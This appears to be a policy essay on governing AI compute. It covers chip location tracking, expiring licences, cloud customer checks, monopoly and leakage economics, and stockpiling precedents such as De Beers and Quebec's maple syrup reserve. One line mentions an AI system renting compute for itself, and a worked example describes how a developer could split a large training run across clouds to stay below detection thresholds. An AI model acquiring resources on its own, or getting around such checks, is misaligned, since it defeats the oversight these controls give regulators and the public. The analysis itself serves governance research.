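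Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could comply but never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence and would check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in a worldwide count that *How to Catch a GPU* cites, though the count may include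 other designers' chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

The bill was close to passing by then. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would provide a way to locate a diverted chip but not to disable it.

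### Licences that expire

A designer could build chips that slow down or stop when their licence runs out. The licence would be a small file, signed with the issuer's cryptographic key, that permits a set period or amount of work. The owner would have to install a new one to restore full speed. In the "offline" version, the chip would not need an internet connection. Nvidia already does something similar for commercial reasons. Its software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines reduces performance if it can't obtain a valid licence.

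The supplier could refuse to renew a chip's licence without knowing where the chip was, but it would have to wait for the current licence to expire. With 30-day licences, a developer that renewed just before the supplier lost confidence in it could still complete a third of a 90-day training run. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but technical faults at the issuer would then cause more disruption.

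Owners would also have a strong motive to break the licensing mechanism. In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to save the cards for gamers during a shortage, but users defeated the limit. An AI licence could be much better protected than that limit was, but the owner of a large cluster would also have far more money to spend on an attack.

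Scher and Thiergart describe a sturdier design, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip controls which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Most of the verification methods in their survey would need years of research first.

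Nvidia objects to any remote shut-off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This is a serious argument, since anyone who stole the means to shut chips down could disable many data centres at once. Nvidia also had sales to protect, as Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China.

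The measures Nvidia announced in November 2026 cover only location. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Four of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include kill switches, and three include offline licences.

### What a cloud provider can see and stop

A cloud provider keeps its chips, so it can cut off a customer at any time in response to their conduct. In October 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim, writing that month, proposed that the US government require checks on every customer whose use would pass a threshold, initially set near the compute used to train models such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have affected few customers.

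The provider could work out the number of operations by multiplying the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the speed of the chip, without seeing the customer's code or data. Orders of this size usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider time to check the customer before the work begins. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

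One proposal would have compute providers treat certain customers as high-risk, such as those with an unclear source of funding or those asking for far more compute than the leading models need. Providers would also confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly to prevent an AI system from renting compute for itself.

The history of banking suggests that such a scheme needs penalties. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also adapted by splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

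Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what a cloud could learn about a customer's work from different kinds of data:

| Data | What the cloud can learn | Does it collect this? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work is training or inference, and how large it is | Yes | Yes, probably by running less efficiently |
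| Activity of processors and memory in each machine | The same, more precisely | Some clouds do | Yes, probably by running less efficiently |
| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is training, and on what | No | – |

A large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of accelerators work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another, but little with the outside. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warn that commercial clouds are messier than such experiments, in which researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer, since a cloud that checked 1,000 innocent jobs might wrongly flag about 50.

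A cloud provider could discover that someone was training a very large model, but not whether the training data included virus sequences or whether the developer had carried out a promised safety test. This is a serious limit if the provider wants to make access depend on safe practice. Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a possible solution. The hardware seals off a customer's work but can certify chosen facts about it. In 2024 nobody had fully proved the technique for this purpose in commercial use. Without such certificates, sealing off the work only makes it harder for the provider to check anything.

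Cutting off a customer is easier than finding out what the customer is doing. A cloud provider can close an account, reduce the number of chips it can use, or stop a single job. Heim and colleagues describe account closure as highly feasible and already widely used. They consider it impossible for providers to block a particular model wherever it runs unless they look at customers' code or data.

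### Customer checks since 2024

US regulators have since adopted customer checks mainly to enforce export controls. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

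The November 2026 rule that preceded Nvidia's halt in Southeast Asia goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had previously advised that the controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals to Chinese companies, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats sarcastically.

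The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. This threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Regulators count the capacity a customer can use at one time, not the total operations it runs over time, and they combine the capacity of linked data centres that share work.

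Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese or belong to another restricted group. If its operator can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed if their use changes.

A supplier that complies will have records and procedures it could also use for safety checks, though they will mainly cover who owns the customer.

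### Acting on the contract

Cloud providers can also enforce their own terms of service without a government order. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's content, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

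By then, seven weeks had passed since the first article, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data within days of publication. Microsoft could block services quickly once it decided to act, but it relied on journalists to tell it where to look, as TSMC had relied on an outside laboratory.

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers add terms on safe AI development, which would let them refuse a careless developer without waiting for legislation. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance is a partial precedent, because it covered what the customer did to other people, while a safety clause would also have to cover what a model might do in future.

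Frontier developers and their cloud providers keep most of their agreements confidential, so it is hard to tell whether any large compute contract lets the supplier stop work because a model seems unsafe. A developer would have reason to resist such a clause, because it would let the supplier end a very expensive training run on its own judgement.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer wants to rent H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If the run achieves 40% of that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and the run requires:

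10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the compute costs about $208 million, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $69 million.

Heim and colleagues estimate the requirement at about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That figure looks too high, because it implies a peak speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. At the peak speed used here, about 38,000 chips would be enough for the same period and utilisation.

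The cloud provider would almost certainly notice this customer, because the order is about 43 times the capacity threshold in the 2026 rule and the provider would have to negotiate the contract in advance. Egan and Heim estimate that the whole development process can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so the customer might also have used a lot of compute before that run.

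Other suppliers would see much less. Nvidia would know that the cloud had bought chips but not necessarily who was renting them, unless it had demanded a say over tenants, as it reportedly did with some neoclouds in 2026. TSMC and the memory makers would have delivered their parts long before the run and know nothing about it.

A developer could make the run harder to notice by splitting it among several cloud providers. If three providers each supplied a third of the chips for 90 days, each would count about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below even the 50% warning. Each would still have a customer renting nearly 11,000 chips for $69 million. That might prompt a careful provider to ask questions, but it would not trigger the check that Egan and Heim proposed.

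The developer could instead use all 32,000 chips at one cloud provider for 30 days and then move to the next. The totals would be the same, but each provider would see the full cluster at work. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers measure the rate of use as well as the total. Providers may have to compare information about their customers to detect a run split among several clouds at the same time. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and suggest a cryptographic method that could limit what the companies reveal to each other.

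Splitting the run is also technically difficult. The chips need fast connections, so developers prefer one large cluster. Clouds also meter the data that enters and leaves, so heavy traffic between data centres could reveal the run. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make splitting easier. Their example of a cluster that could contribute to a larger run has 5,000 chips, and seven of those clusters would be enough for this run if together they worked as efficiently as a single cluster.

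If the developer already owns the chips, no cloud provider is involved. Nvidia might have a record of the sale, and a location check might confirm that the chips had not moved, but neither would reveal the training run. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a worldwide count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and this run would need less than 1% of them.

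Some of the largest developers are also their own cloud providers. Google is one, so no outside cloud could suspend its account. Heim and colleagues warn that even when the cloud and the developer are separate companies, close financial ties give them a strong incentive to collude on false reports. Of these means, only an expiring licence could directly stop a run on chips that a designer has already sold, and the designer would usually have to build it in before the sale.

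## Would market power alone slow AI development?

Chip suppliers might slow AI without refusing unsafe customers. A company with little competition makes more money by selling fewer units at a higher price, so customers get fewer chips than they would in a competitive industry. If those chips endanger other people, the restriction may do some good. This argument works in theory, but market power explains little of the 2026 shortage, and it would not necessarily keep chips from dangerous users in particular.

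### Monopoly and outside harm

Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful product by the amount of harm it does to outsiders. In 1969 James Buchanan pointed out that this can backfire if the seller is a monopolist, because a monopolist already produces less than a competitive industry would. A simple model shows when the monopolist's restriction is enough without a tax.

Suppose the demand for chips is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 20 to make and does harm h to people who neither buy nor sell it.

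Competition pushes the price down to the cost of 20, so 100 − Q = 20 and buyers get 80 units. A monopolist must lower its price on every unit to sell one more. Its revenue is (100 − Q) × Q, so its marginal revenue, the amount each extra unit adds, is 100 − 2Q. It stops when this equals 20, selling 40 units at a price of 60. If we count the harm h from each unit as a cost, the best output for society satisfies 100 − Q = 20 + h, so Q = 80 − h.

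The monopolist therefore produces the right amount when h is 40, which equals its mark-up (60 minus 20). It restricts output too much when h is below 40 and too little when h is above 40. The next table gives the net benefit to society, which is the value to buyers minus production costs and outside harm.

| Harm per unit (h) | Best output | Net benefit at best output | Net benefit under competition (80 units) | Net benefit under monopoly (40 units) |
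|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 40 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | 200 | −1,600 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −3,200 | −800 |

Monopoly is better than competition whenever the harm per unit, h, is above 20. But when h is 80, the best output is zero, and the monopolist still makes 40 units.

The model also supports Buchanan's warning. If h is 40 and the government adds a tax of 40, the monopolist's cost rises to 60, it makes only 20 units, and net benefit falls from 800 to 600. A chip supplier that already restricts output for profit could likewise cut too much if it restricted output further for safety.

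Whatever the demand curve, a mark-up is the right correction only if it equals the harm that the average chip does to outsiders. At Nvidia's expected gross margin, a chip that sold for $30,000 would carry a mark-up of about $22,000, so the average chip would have to do roughly that much harm. The average is very hard to estimate, since most chips may do almost no harm while a few contribute to a disaster.

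Output falls further when several companies along a supply chain each have market power. Suppose a memory monopolist with a cost of 20 per unit sells to a chip monopolist that has no other costs. At a memory price of w, the chip company buys (100 − w) ÷ 2 units. The memory company earns the most by setting w at 60, so buyers get only 20 chips, at a price of 80 each. Contracts that fix quantities as well as prices can prevent this further reduction, and Nvidia has signed many long-term supply contracts.

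### How long the delay would be

In this model, a monopolist makes half as many chips as a competitive industry, however high demand climbs. Its output grows at the same percentage rate, so monopoly delays AI development by a fixed time but doesn't keep slowing it down.

The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, halving the compute for every training run would put developers six months behind. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites, the delay would be a little over three months. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms did not improve, developers would be a year behind.

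These figures apply if the largest training runs shrink as much as other uses of AI chips. Frontier developers can outbid most other buyers, so their delay would probably be shorter.

### The conservationist's friend

Economists noticed a similar effect in mining. Hotelling (1931) wrote that monopoly tends to hold production below the best rate, which he considered a fault. Solow (1974) pointed out in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía* that a monopolist will generally exhaust a mine more slowly than competing firms would, which helps anyone who wants resources to last longer than competition allows.

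Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a monopolist may not deplete a resource much more slowly than competing owners would. The owner of a mine has a fixed stock and decides when to sell it. If extraction costs nothing, competing owners will spread out their sales only if the price rises at the rate of interest, while a monopolist spreads out its sales so that marginal revenue rises at that rate.

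The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want for each 1% change in price. If elasticity stays constant, marginal revenue is a fixed fraction of the price, so the two rise at the same rate and the monopolist empties the mine on the same schedule as competing firms would. The monopolist extracts more slowly if extraction is costly, or if new substitutes make demand more elastic over time. The article *Monopoly exploitation of an exhaustible resource* identifies cases in which a monopolist uses up a resource faster than is best for society.

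This objection doesn't apply to chips because they don't come from a fixed stock. Stiglitz contrasts a mine with an ordinary commodity, where a monopolist sells less in total than competing firms would. But a chip company has less reason to delay production than a mine owner. Ore left in the ground can be sold next year, perhaps at a higher price, whereas a packaging line that stands idle for three months loses that output for good. Finished chips also become less competitive as newer generations arrive.

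### Is the scarcity chosen?

The monopolist in the model could make 80 units but chooses to make 40. Suppose a shortage of memory and packaging limits the industry to 30. A monopolist and competing firms would both sell all 30 at a price of 70, so market power would make no difference. If the limit were 60, competing firms would sell 60 units at a price of 40, while the monopolist would sell 40 and leave a third of its capacity idle.

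Nvidia looks much more like the company with a limit of 30. Huang said supply was limiting its growth, and the company has reserved memory years ahead and is paying to expand packaging. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also finds that demand often exceeds supply in the markets for AI computing infrastructure.

Nvidia's queue points the same way, because a monopolist that restricted output to raise its price would charge enough to leave no queue.

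Its suppliers may be a different matter, since today's capacity depends on what memory makers and TSMC decided to build several years ago. *Production Capacity for Durable Goods* (2001) argues that an industry with imperfect competition supplies its market more slowly to keep the price up. Memory makers could have underbuilt for that reason or because they failed to foresee the demand for AI, and the shortage would look the same in either case.

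Market power may therefore matter more later. If memory and packaging capacity catch up with demand, Nvidia will have to decide whether to use all of that capacity. Its own restraint would reduce the supply of chips only at that point.

### Careful users or rich ones

A higher price excludes the buyers who value chips least. In the model, raising the price from 20 to 60 eliminates sales of the 40 units whose buyers would have paid between 20 and 60. If all the danger comes from frontier training runs, and these account for the 10 units whose buyers would pay more than 90, then monopoly halves the number of chips sold without reducing the danger.

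High chip prices would probably make a university AI safety laboratory give up sooner than a frontier developer, though this example is extreme. They would stop a dangerous group only if it was poor or needed a lot of compute.

A higher price could still slow frontier developers if their budgets were fixed. A developer with $1 billion to spend gets half as much compute when the price doubles. But many developers raise money from investors who expect more compute to bring in more revenue, so developers' budgets may grow with the price.

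### Selling something that lasts

An accelerator works for years, which can make it hard for a monopolist to keep restricting supply. In 1972 Ronald Coase imagined a single owner of all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell some of it at the monopoly price and keep the rest off the market. But once the buyers willing to pay that price have bought, the owner can earn more by selling additional land at a lower price, then more at a still lower one.

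The chip monopolist faces the same temptation if its chips never wear out and demand stays the same. After it sells 40 units at 60, none of the remaining buyers would pay more than 60. Its most profitable next step is to sell 20 more at 40, then 10 at 30, then 5 at 25. That brings the total to 75 units, close to the 80 that would sell in a competitive market. Buyers who see this coming won't pay 60. Coase conjectured that if the seller could revise its price quickly enough, it would have to charge little more than cost from the start.

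The conjecture is weaker for goods that wear out, because owners keep buying replacements. Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, found that the seller can then keep earning monopoly profits while buyers hold a smaller stock than they would under competition, though the model also allows the outcome Coase predicted. Stewart (1980) found that monopolists extracting a durable resource, such as a metal, in many cases start with a high price, lower it over time and at first produce more slowly than competing firms. In *Production Capacity for Durable Goods*, a monopolist that competes with its own future sales is the slowest to fill the market.

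Waiting for lower prices has so far been a poor strategy for users of AI chips, since even rents for old Hopper chips have risen. Demand is growing and newer chips replace older ones, so Nvidia is far from running out of eager buyers. If demand growth slowed, the chips Nvidia had already sold would start to compete with its new ones.

A supplier can protect itself by renting out its chips instead of selling them. It then bears the loss if it supplies too many and rents fall, so it has a reason to limit supply. Cloud companies are in this position, but Nvidia sells most of its chips and has to worry about resale.

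### Rival chips and better algorithms

High prices also encourage customers to look for substitutes. Solow described a "backstop" technology, a costly but practically inexhaustible substitute that caps the price of a natural resource. One of his examples was oil made from coal, then estimated to cost seven or eight dollars a barrel. The cap was imperfect, because investors might not build the plants if they thought oil producers could cut their prices and ruin them.

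A start-up that designs accelerators takes a similar risk, since Nvidia's margin leaves it plenty of room to cut prices. Google is less exposed because it uses the accelerators it designs.

Andrade de Sá modelled an oil cartel that takes account of substitutes when it sets its price. The cartel tolerates ordinary substitutes but charges the highest price that still deters those that could replace oil on a large scale. A chip supplier using this strategy would restrict output less than the simple model predicts, and least when a strong rival was close to entering the market. This might also explain Nvidia's willingness to leave customers waiting, though it could instead be looking after customers it wants to keep.

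Scarcity may also push developers to use chips more efficiently. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points to DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 while under severe export restrictions. The company claimed that the model rivalled leading models at a fraction of the cost. Gomes concludes that restrictions on access cannot by themselves prevent the development of highly capable models, and that they push users towards smuggled chips, larger numbers of weaker chips and unsupervised providers.

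The case shows that a developer can do well with limited hardware, but not that scarcity caused the improvement, because other developers were also cutting their costs at the time. If finding better algorithms depends on scale, a shortage could even slow the search while giving developers more reason to look.

### Leakage

Leakage is the share of a supply cut that other suppliers make up. It depends on how strongly they and the buyers respond to the resulting price rise. Let s be the other suppliers' share of the market, e their supply elasticity (how many per cent more they sell when the price rises by 1%) and d the elasticity of demand, which is negative.

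Suppose a supplier cuts its sales by an amount equal to c per cent of the whole market, and the price rises by x per cent as a result. The other suppliers add e × s × x per cent of the market, and buyers reduce their purchases by |d| × x per cent. Together these must equal the cut:

c = (e·s + |d|) × x

Leakage is the part that the other suppliers add, divided by the cut:

L = e·s·x ÷ c = e·s ÷ (|d| + e·s)

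*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) has an equivalent expression for a group of countries that reduces its fossil fuel output, using the slopes of supply and demand instead of elasticities.

The table applies the formula to a cut equal to 10% of the market. The 14% share for other suppliers is what remains after Nvidia's estimated 86% of accelerators, and the 50% column shows a market where rivals have grown. The elasticities are illustrative, not measured.

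| | Others have 14% of the market | Others have 50% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity of others (e) | 1 | 2 |
| Demand elasticity (d) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leakage | 22% | 67% |
| Rise in price | 16% | 7% |
| Fall in total supply | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Change in the cutting supplier's revenue | +2% | −15% |

The last row matters most for a supplier that cares about profit. When rivals are small and slow to expand, the supplier earns more by cutting output, so it would have reason to cut even if it didn't care about safety. When rivals are large and quick to expand, cutting output loses the supplier 15% of its revenue, and rivals replace two-thirds of what it withheld. Suppliers would therefore most need a safety motive in the market where cutting output restricts compute the least.

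Nvidia hasn't made the supply cut that would be profitable if the 14% column were right. It may believe that higher prices would lead customers to buy far fewer of its chips over several years, or lead more of them to design their own.

The formula also assumes that the cut doesn't make it easier for rivals to produce. This assumption fails for AI chips, because rivals could use the memory and packaging that Nvidia gave up. They might then replace nearly all the missing chips even if the price of accelerators hardly changed. If Nvidia kept this supply but left it unused, leakage could be close to zero for a while.

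Leakage usually grows over time. Harstad reports that most estimates of carbon leakage, the share of some countries' emissions cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere, lie between 5% and 25%. But one long-term study, which allowed firms to enter and leave the market, found that leakage could reach 130%, which means the cuts would increase total emissions. Chip factories also take years to build, so an early estimate of leakage from restricting chip supply could be too low.

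The effect of a supply cut also depends on who makes up the shortfall. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a forum post, asks whether a 95% fall in GPU production for a few years would delay advanced AI. One commenter objects that any company that didn't join the cut would benefit enormously and might be among those least interested in safety.

### Buying supply to leave it unused

Harstad proposes addressing leakage by buying the supply that others would use to fill the gap. Countries that want to limit climate change would buy foreign coal, oil and gas deposits and leave them in the ground. They would choose deposits that are barely worth exploiting, because the owners would sell those cheaply.

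Suppose coal sells for 60 a tonne and one deposit costs 58 a tonne to mine. Its owner makes 2 a tonne and would accept an offer of 3. If each tonne mined does the buyers 40 of harm, they gain by paying 3 to keep it in the ground. They also have no reason to mine it later, since they would earn 2 and suffer 40 of harm.

Once the buyers own every deposit that a modest price rise would bring into use, other countries can't respond to the buyers' production cuts by producing more. In the leakage formula, e falls to zero and so does L. Harstad proves that, in his model, trade in deposits continues until the world produces and consumes the ideal amount of fuel, even though many countries never join a climate agreement.

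Similar purchases have happened on a small scale. In 1987 Conservation International and a foundation paid $100,000 for $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt, in exchange for the protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

The equivalent for chips would be to buy the memory, packaging or factory capacity that rivals could otherwise use to expand. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments show that one company can reserve capacity on a huge scale, although Nvidia intends to use that capacity to make chips. The same method would restrict compute only if several conditions were met.

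Buying chip capacity to keep it out of use would require spare capacity that was cheap to buy. Harstad's buyers pay little because the deposits they want earn almost nothing. During a chip shortage, nearly every unit of high-bandwidth memory goes into a very profitable product, so a buyer would have to outbid companies that want to use it. Buying capacity would cost less in a glut, when prices were close to costs and some factories stood idle.

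Suppliers would also have to be unable to expand production. Nobody can create a new coal deposit, but a memory maker that sells its whole output at a high price has the money and the motive to build another factory. The buyer would therefore also have to purchase something that manufacturers cannot quickly add, such as ASML's EUV lithography machines. A chip buyer would also have to pay for new output every year, whereas a country buys a coal deposit only once.

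Finally, the buyer would have to gain from leaving the capacity unused. Harstad's countries do, because they would otherwise suffer the harm they prevent. A chip company would bear the whole cost of idle capacity and receive only a small part of the benefit, so once it owned the components, it would profit most by making chips from them. A government or a group of charitable donors would have a better reason to leave them unused, if either could afford to outbid Nvidia.

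## How do stockpiling and rationing work in markets run for profit?

In several markets, sellers or investors have kept goods scarce to make money. Some did so for decades by stockpiling, choosing their buyers and setting production quotas, methods a chip supplier could also use for safety. Their experience suggests that finished AI chips would be very expensive to stockpile, and that suppliers would struggle to keep a pact without government backing.

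### De Beers

De Beers, a South African company, was the world's main supplier of rough (uncut) diamonds from 1888. Its own mines produced only about half of world supply, so it persuaded other producers to sell through it. In 1935 it formally adopted this single channel, later called the Central Selling Organisation (CSO). Each producer received a fixed share of total sales and paid a fee of 10% to 20%. Shor (2005), in *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Today's Diamond Industry*, reports that the CSO still controlled about 80% of the $5.5 billion world market in 1993.

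The CSO mixed the stones from all its sources, sorted them by size, shape and quality, and sold them ten times a year at events called "sights". Only chosen clients could buy. De Beers offered each client a selection at a set price, and the client could accept or refuse the offer but not negotiate. When demand was weak, the CSO stored stones or bought fewer from the mines, which then had to store the rest.

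Any producer could gain by selling outside the channel, because the other producers' restraint kept prices high. According to Skyjems, a jeweller's website and not a strong source, De Beers threatened to flood the market with stockpiled stones until selling independently was no longer profitable. If so, De Beers used the stockpile to deter independent selling as well as to buffer supply.

In 1990 De Beers also lent the Soviet Union $1 billion in return for exclusive rights to sell the country's new diamond production for five years. But the deal left out the existing Soviet stockpile, worth an estimated $3 billion, and stones meant for polishing inside the country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some Russian factories did little more than polish one small window on a rough stone and export it as a finished diamond. About $5 billion of rough diamonds leaked onto the market this way and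 through other loopholes in the mid-1990s.

Independent miners in Angola added to the oversupply. The CSO reportedly spent $600 million in 1996 alone buying their stones to keep them off the market. The stones were mostly of good quality, so the purchases supported the price of better diamonds while small, cheap ones lost value. De Beers also cut its purchases from every producer by 25%. The owners of Argyle, an Australian mine that produced huge numbers of small diamonds, thought De Beers had neglected their part of the market and stopped selling through the CSO in 1996.

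The stockpile grew to $4.8 billion, about ten months of world sales at the 1993 level. De Beers had bought the Angolan stones with its own money, but investors saw the growing stock as a liability. According to the trade magazine JCK, they treated it as "a virtually worthless pile of rocks".

De Beers abandoned single-channel selling in June 2000, after 65 years, and sold billions of dollars' worth of its diamond stockpile over the next few years. By 2010 it had about 40% of world production, according to JCK (2010). Canada, which mined almost no diamonds before 1998, produced 11.2 million carats in 2003. Prices became less stable without the stockpile. At the start of the 2008 financial crisis, prices at one large mining company's sales fell by 30%, but the industry survived.

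Laboratory-grown diamonds came too late to break the channel. In 2010 JCK still described them as future competition. They have since become a cheap alternative to mined stones. The old system would probably have found them harder to absorb than any new mine, because De Beers could buy up a mine's output, whereas a laboratory can keep growing more diamonds.

### The memory-chip cartel

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory in computers. As the technology matured, one company's chips became interchangeable with another's, so makers competed mainly on price. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes a cartel of at least ten makers that fixed DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. US prosecutors dated the conspiracy from April 1999 to June 2002, according to eWeek.

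The companies shared information to charge uniform prices to large buyers such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard. They needed to know whether anyone was secretly undercutting the agreed price, but they did not need a stockpile. InternetNews' *Samsung Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing* reports that Samsung exchanged sales information to monitor and enforce the scheme. An illegal cartel can't sue a member that cheats, so the other members' main remedy is to cut their own prices too, which ends the cartel's benefit for all of them.

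The US government opened its investigation in 2002 after sharp price rises the year before, according to Out-Law News' *Chip maker faces $300 million fine for price fixing* (2005). Micron was the first cartel member to come forward with evidence and escaped prosecution under a leniency programme, but one of its regional sales managers pleaded guilty to obstruction and admitted withholding and altering documents.

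Samsung paid a $300 million fine, Hynix $185 million and Infineon $160 million. Four Infineon executives served four to six months in prison and paid fines of $250,000 each, according to the Department of Justice. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million.

Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK Hynix) are also the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators. That market is more concentrated than the DRAM market was. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported shares of 31%, 17%, 15% and 14% for the four largest DRAM makers, which together contribute about 1,670 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index for high-bandwidth memory is at least 4,174.

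Because there are only three makers, they would find it easier to agree on a limit and to notice when one of them exceeded it. But the OECD considers collusion less likely where technology changes quickly and one company is much larger than its rivals, and both are true of high-bandwidth memory. The leniency programme also gives each company a reason to report the others first.

### Quebec's maple syrup reserve

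Quebec law supports limits on the supply of maple syrup. The province makes about 72% of the world's syrup, according to CTV News. A producers' organisation that operates under provincial law sets production quotas and prices and manages a strategic reserve, according to Money.ca. It represents more than 11,000 producers.

Quotas give the organisation power over individual farmers. La Financière agricole, Quebec's farm insurance agency, insures only producers with a quota of at least 2,000 pounds and requires them to report their deliveries and sales. The organisation has also taken farmers to court for selling outside the system. Producers help finance the reserve by waiting for part of their payment until the syrup sells, though the guide by Québec Maple Syrup Producers lists a programme that pays them advances.

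The maple syrup reserve can store about 150 million pounds, according to RFD-TV's *Canadian group taps maple syrup reserves to meet export demand*. It held about 105 million at the start of 2021 (Taipei Times, 2021). That year, after a short spring and strong demand, the organisation released roughly 50 million pounds, almost half the stock, according to CNN. A more recent, unofficial estimate from Money.ca puts the stock at 50 million to 60 million pounds. That is about a quarter of the 2026 crop, which Gregg (2026), in *Quebec looks at a near record harvest and record sales*, puts at 229.5 million pounds.

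The system has lasted more than 25 years, even though thieves stole C$18.7 million worth of syrup from the reserve about a decade before the 2021 release. Growing demand is now a greater strain. International demand rose by 19% in a year, according to Global News (2026), and the organisation had to draw on the reserve again. It has allowed producers to tap more trees and expects the seven million new taps to add 20 million pounds a year by 2028.

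The reserve therefore smooths supply without reducing it over time. Producers sell from the reserve when syrup is scarce and make more when the reserve runs low. A chip supplier that wanted to slow AI would instead have to keep its stockpile closed while customers were desperate for chips.

### Uranium funds

The Sprott Physical Uranium Trust, a Canadian investment fund founded in 2021, buys and stores uranium so that investors can profit if the price rises. Investors can sell their units to one another but can't redeem them, so a panic would not force the trust to sell uranium. Sprott's *Interim Report to Unitholders* (2026) shows that the trust held 81.4 million pounds on 30 June 2026 and had no portfolio turnover from 2022 onwards.

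Yellow Cake, a similar London-listed company, held another 23.2 million pounds. Its *Quarterly Operating Update* (2026) puts world mine output at 175 million pounds in 2025, so the two funds together hold the equivalent of about 60% of a year's production.

Sprott's purchases appear to have raised the price. Uranium for prompt delivery rose from $30.40 to $50 a pound in about a month in 2021, and S&P Global (2021) found that most analysts pointed to Sprott's buying. In June 2025 the price rose by almost 9% in a day on news that the trust had raised money to buy more (S&P Global, 2025).

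Mines have also increased production. World output rose by 15 million pounds in 2025, while the trust bought 8.67 million, according to *Sprott kicks off new year with 100,000-lb uranium buy* (2026). US output more than tripled, from 657,000 pounds to 2.1 million. Miners were responding to expected demand from new reactors as well, so the funds' purchases explain only part of the increase.

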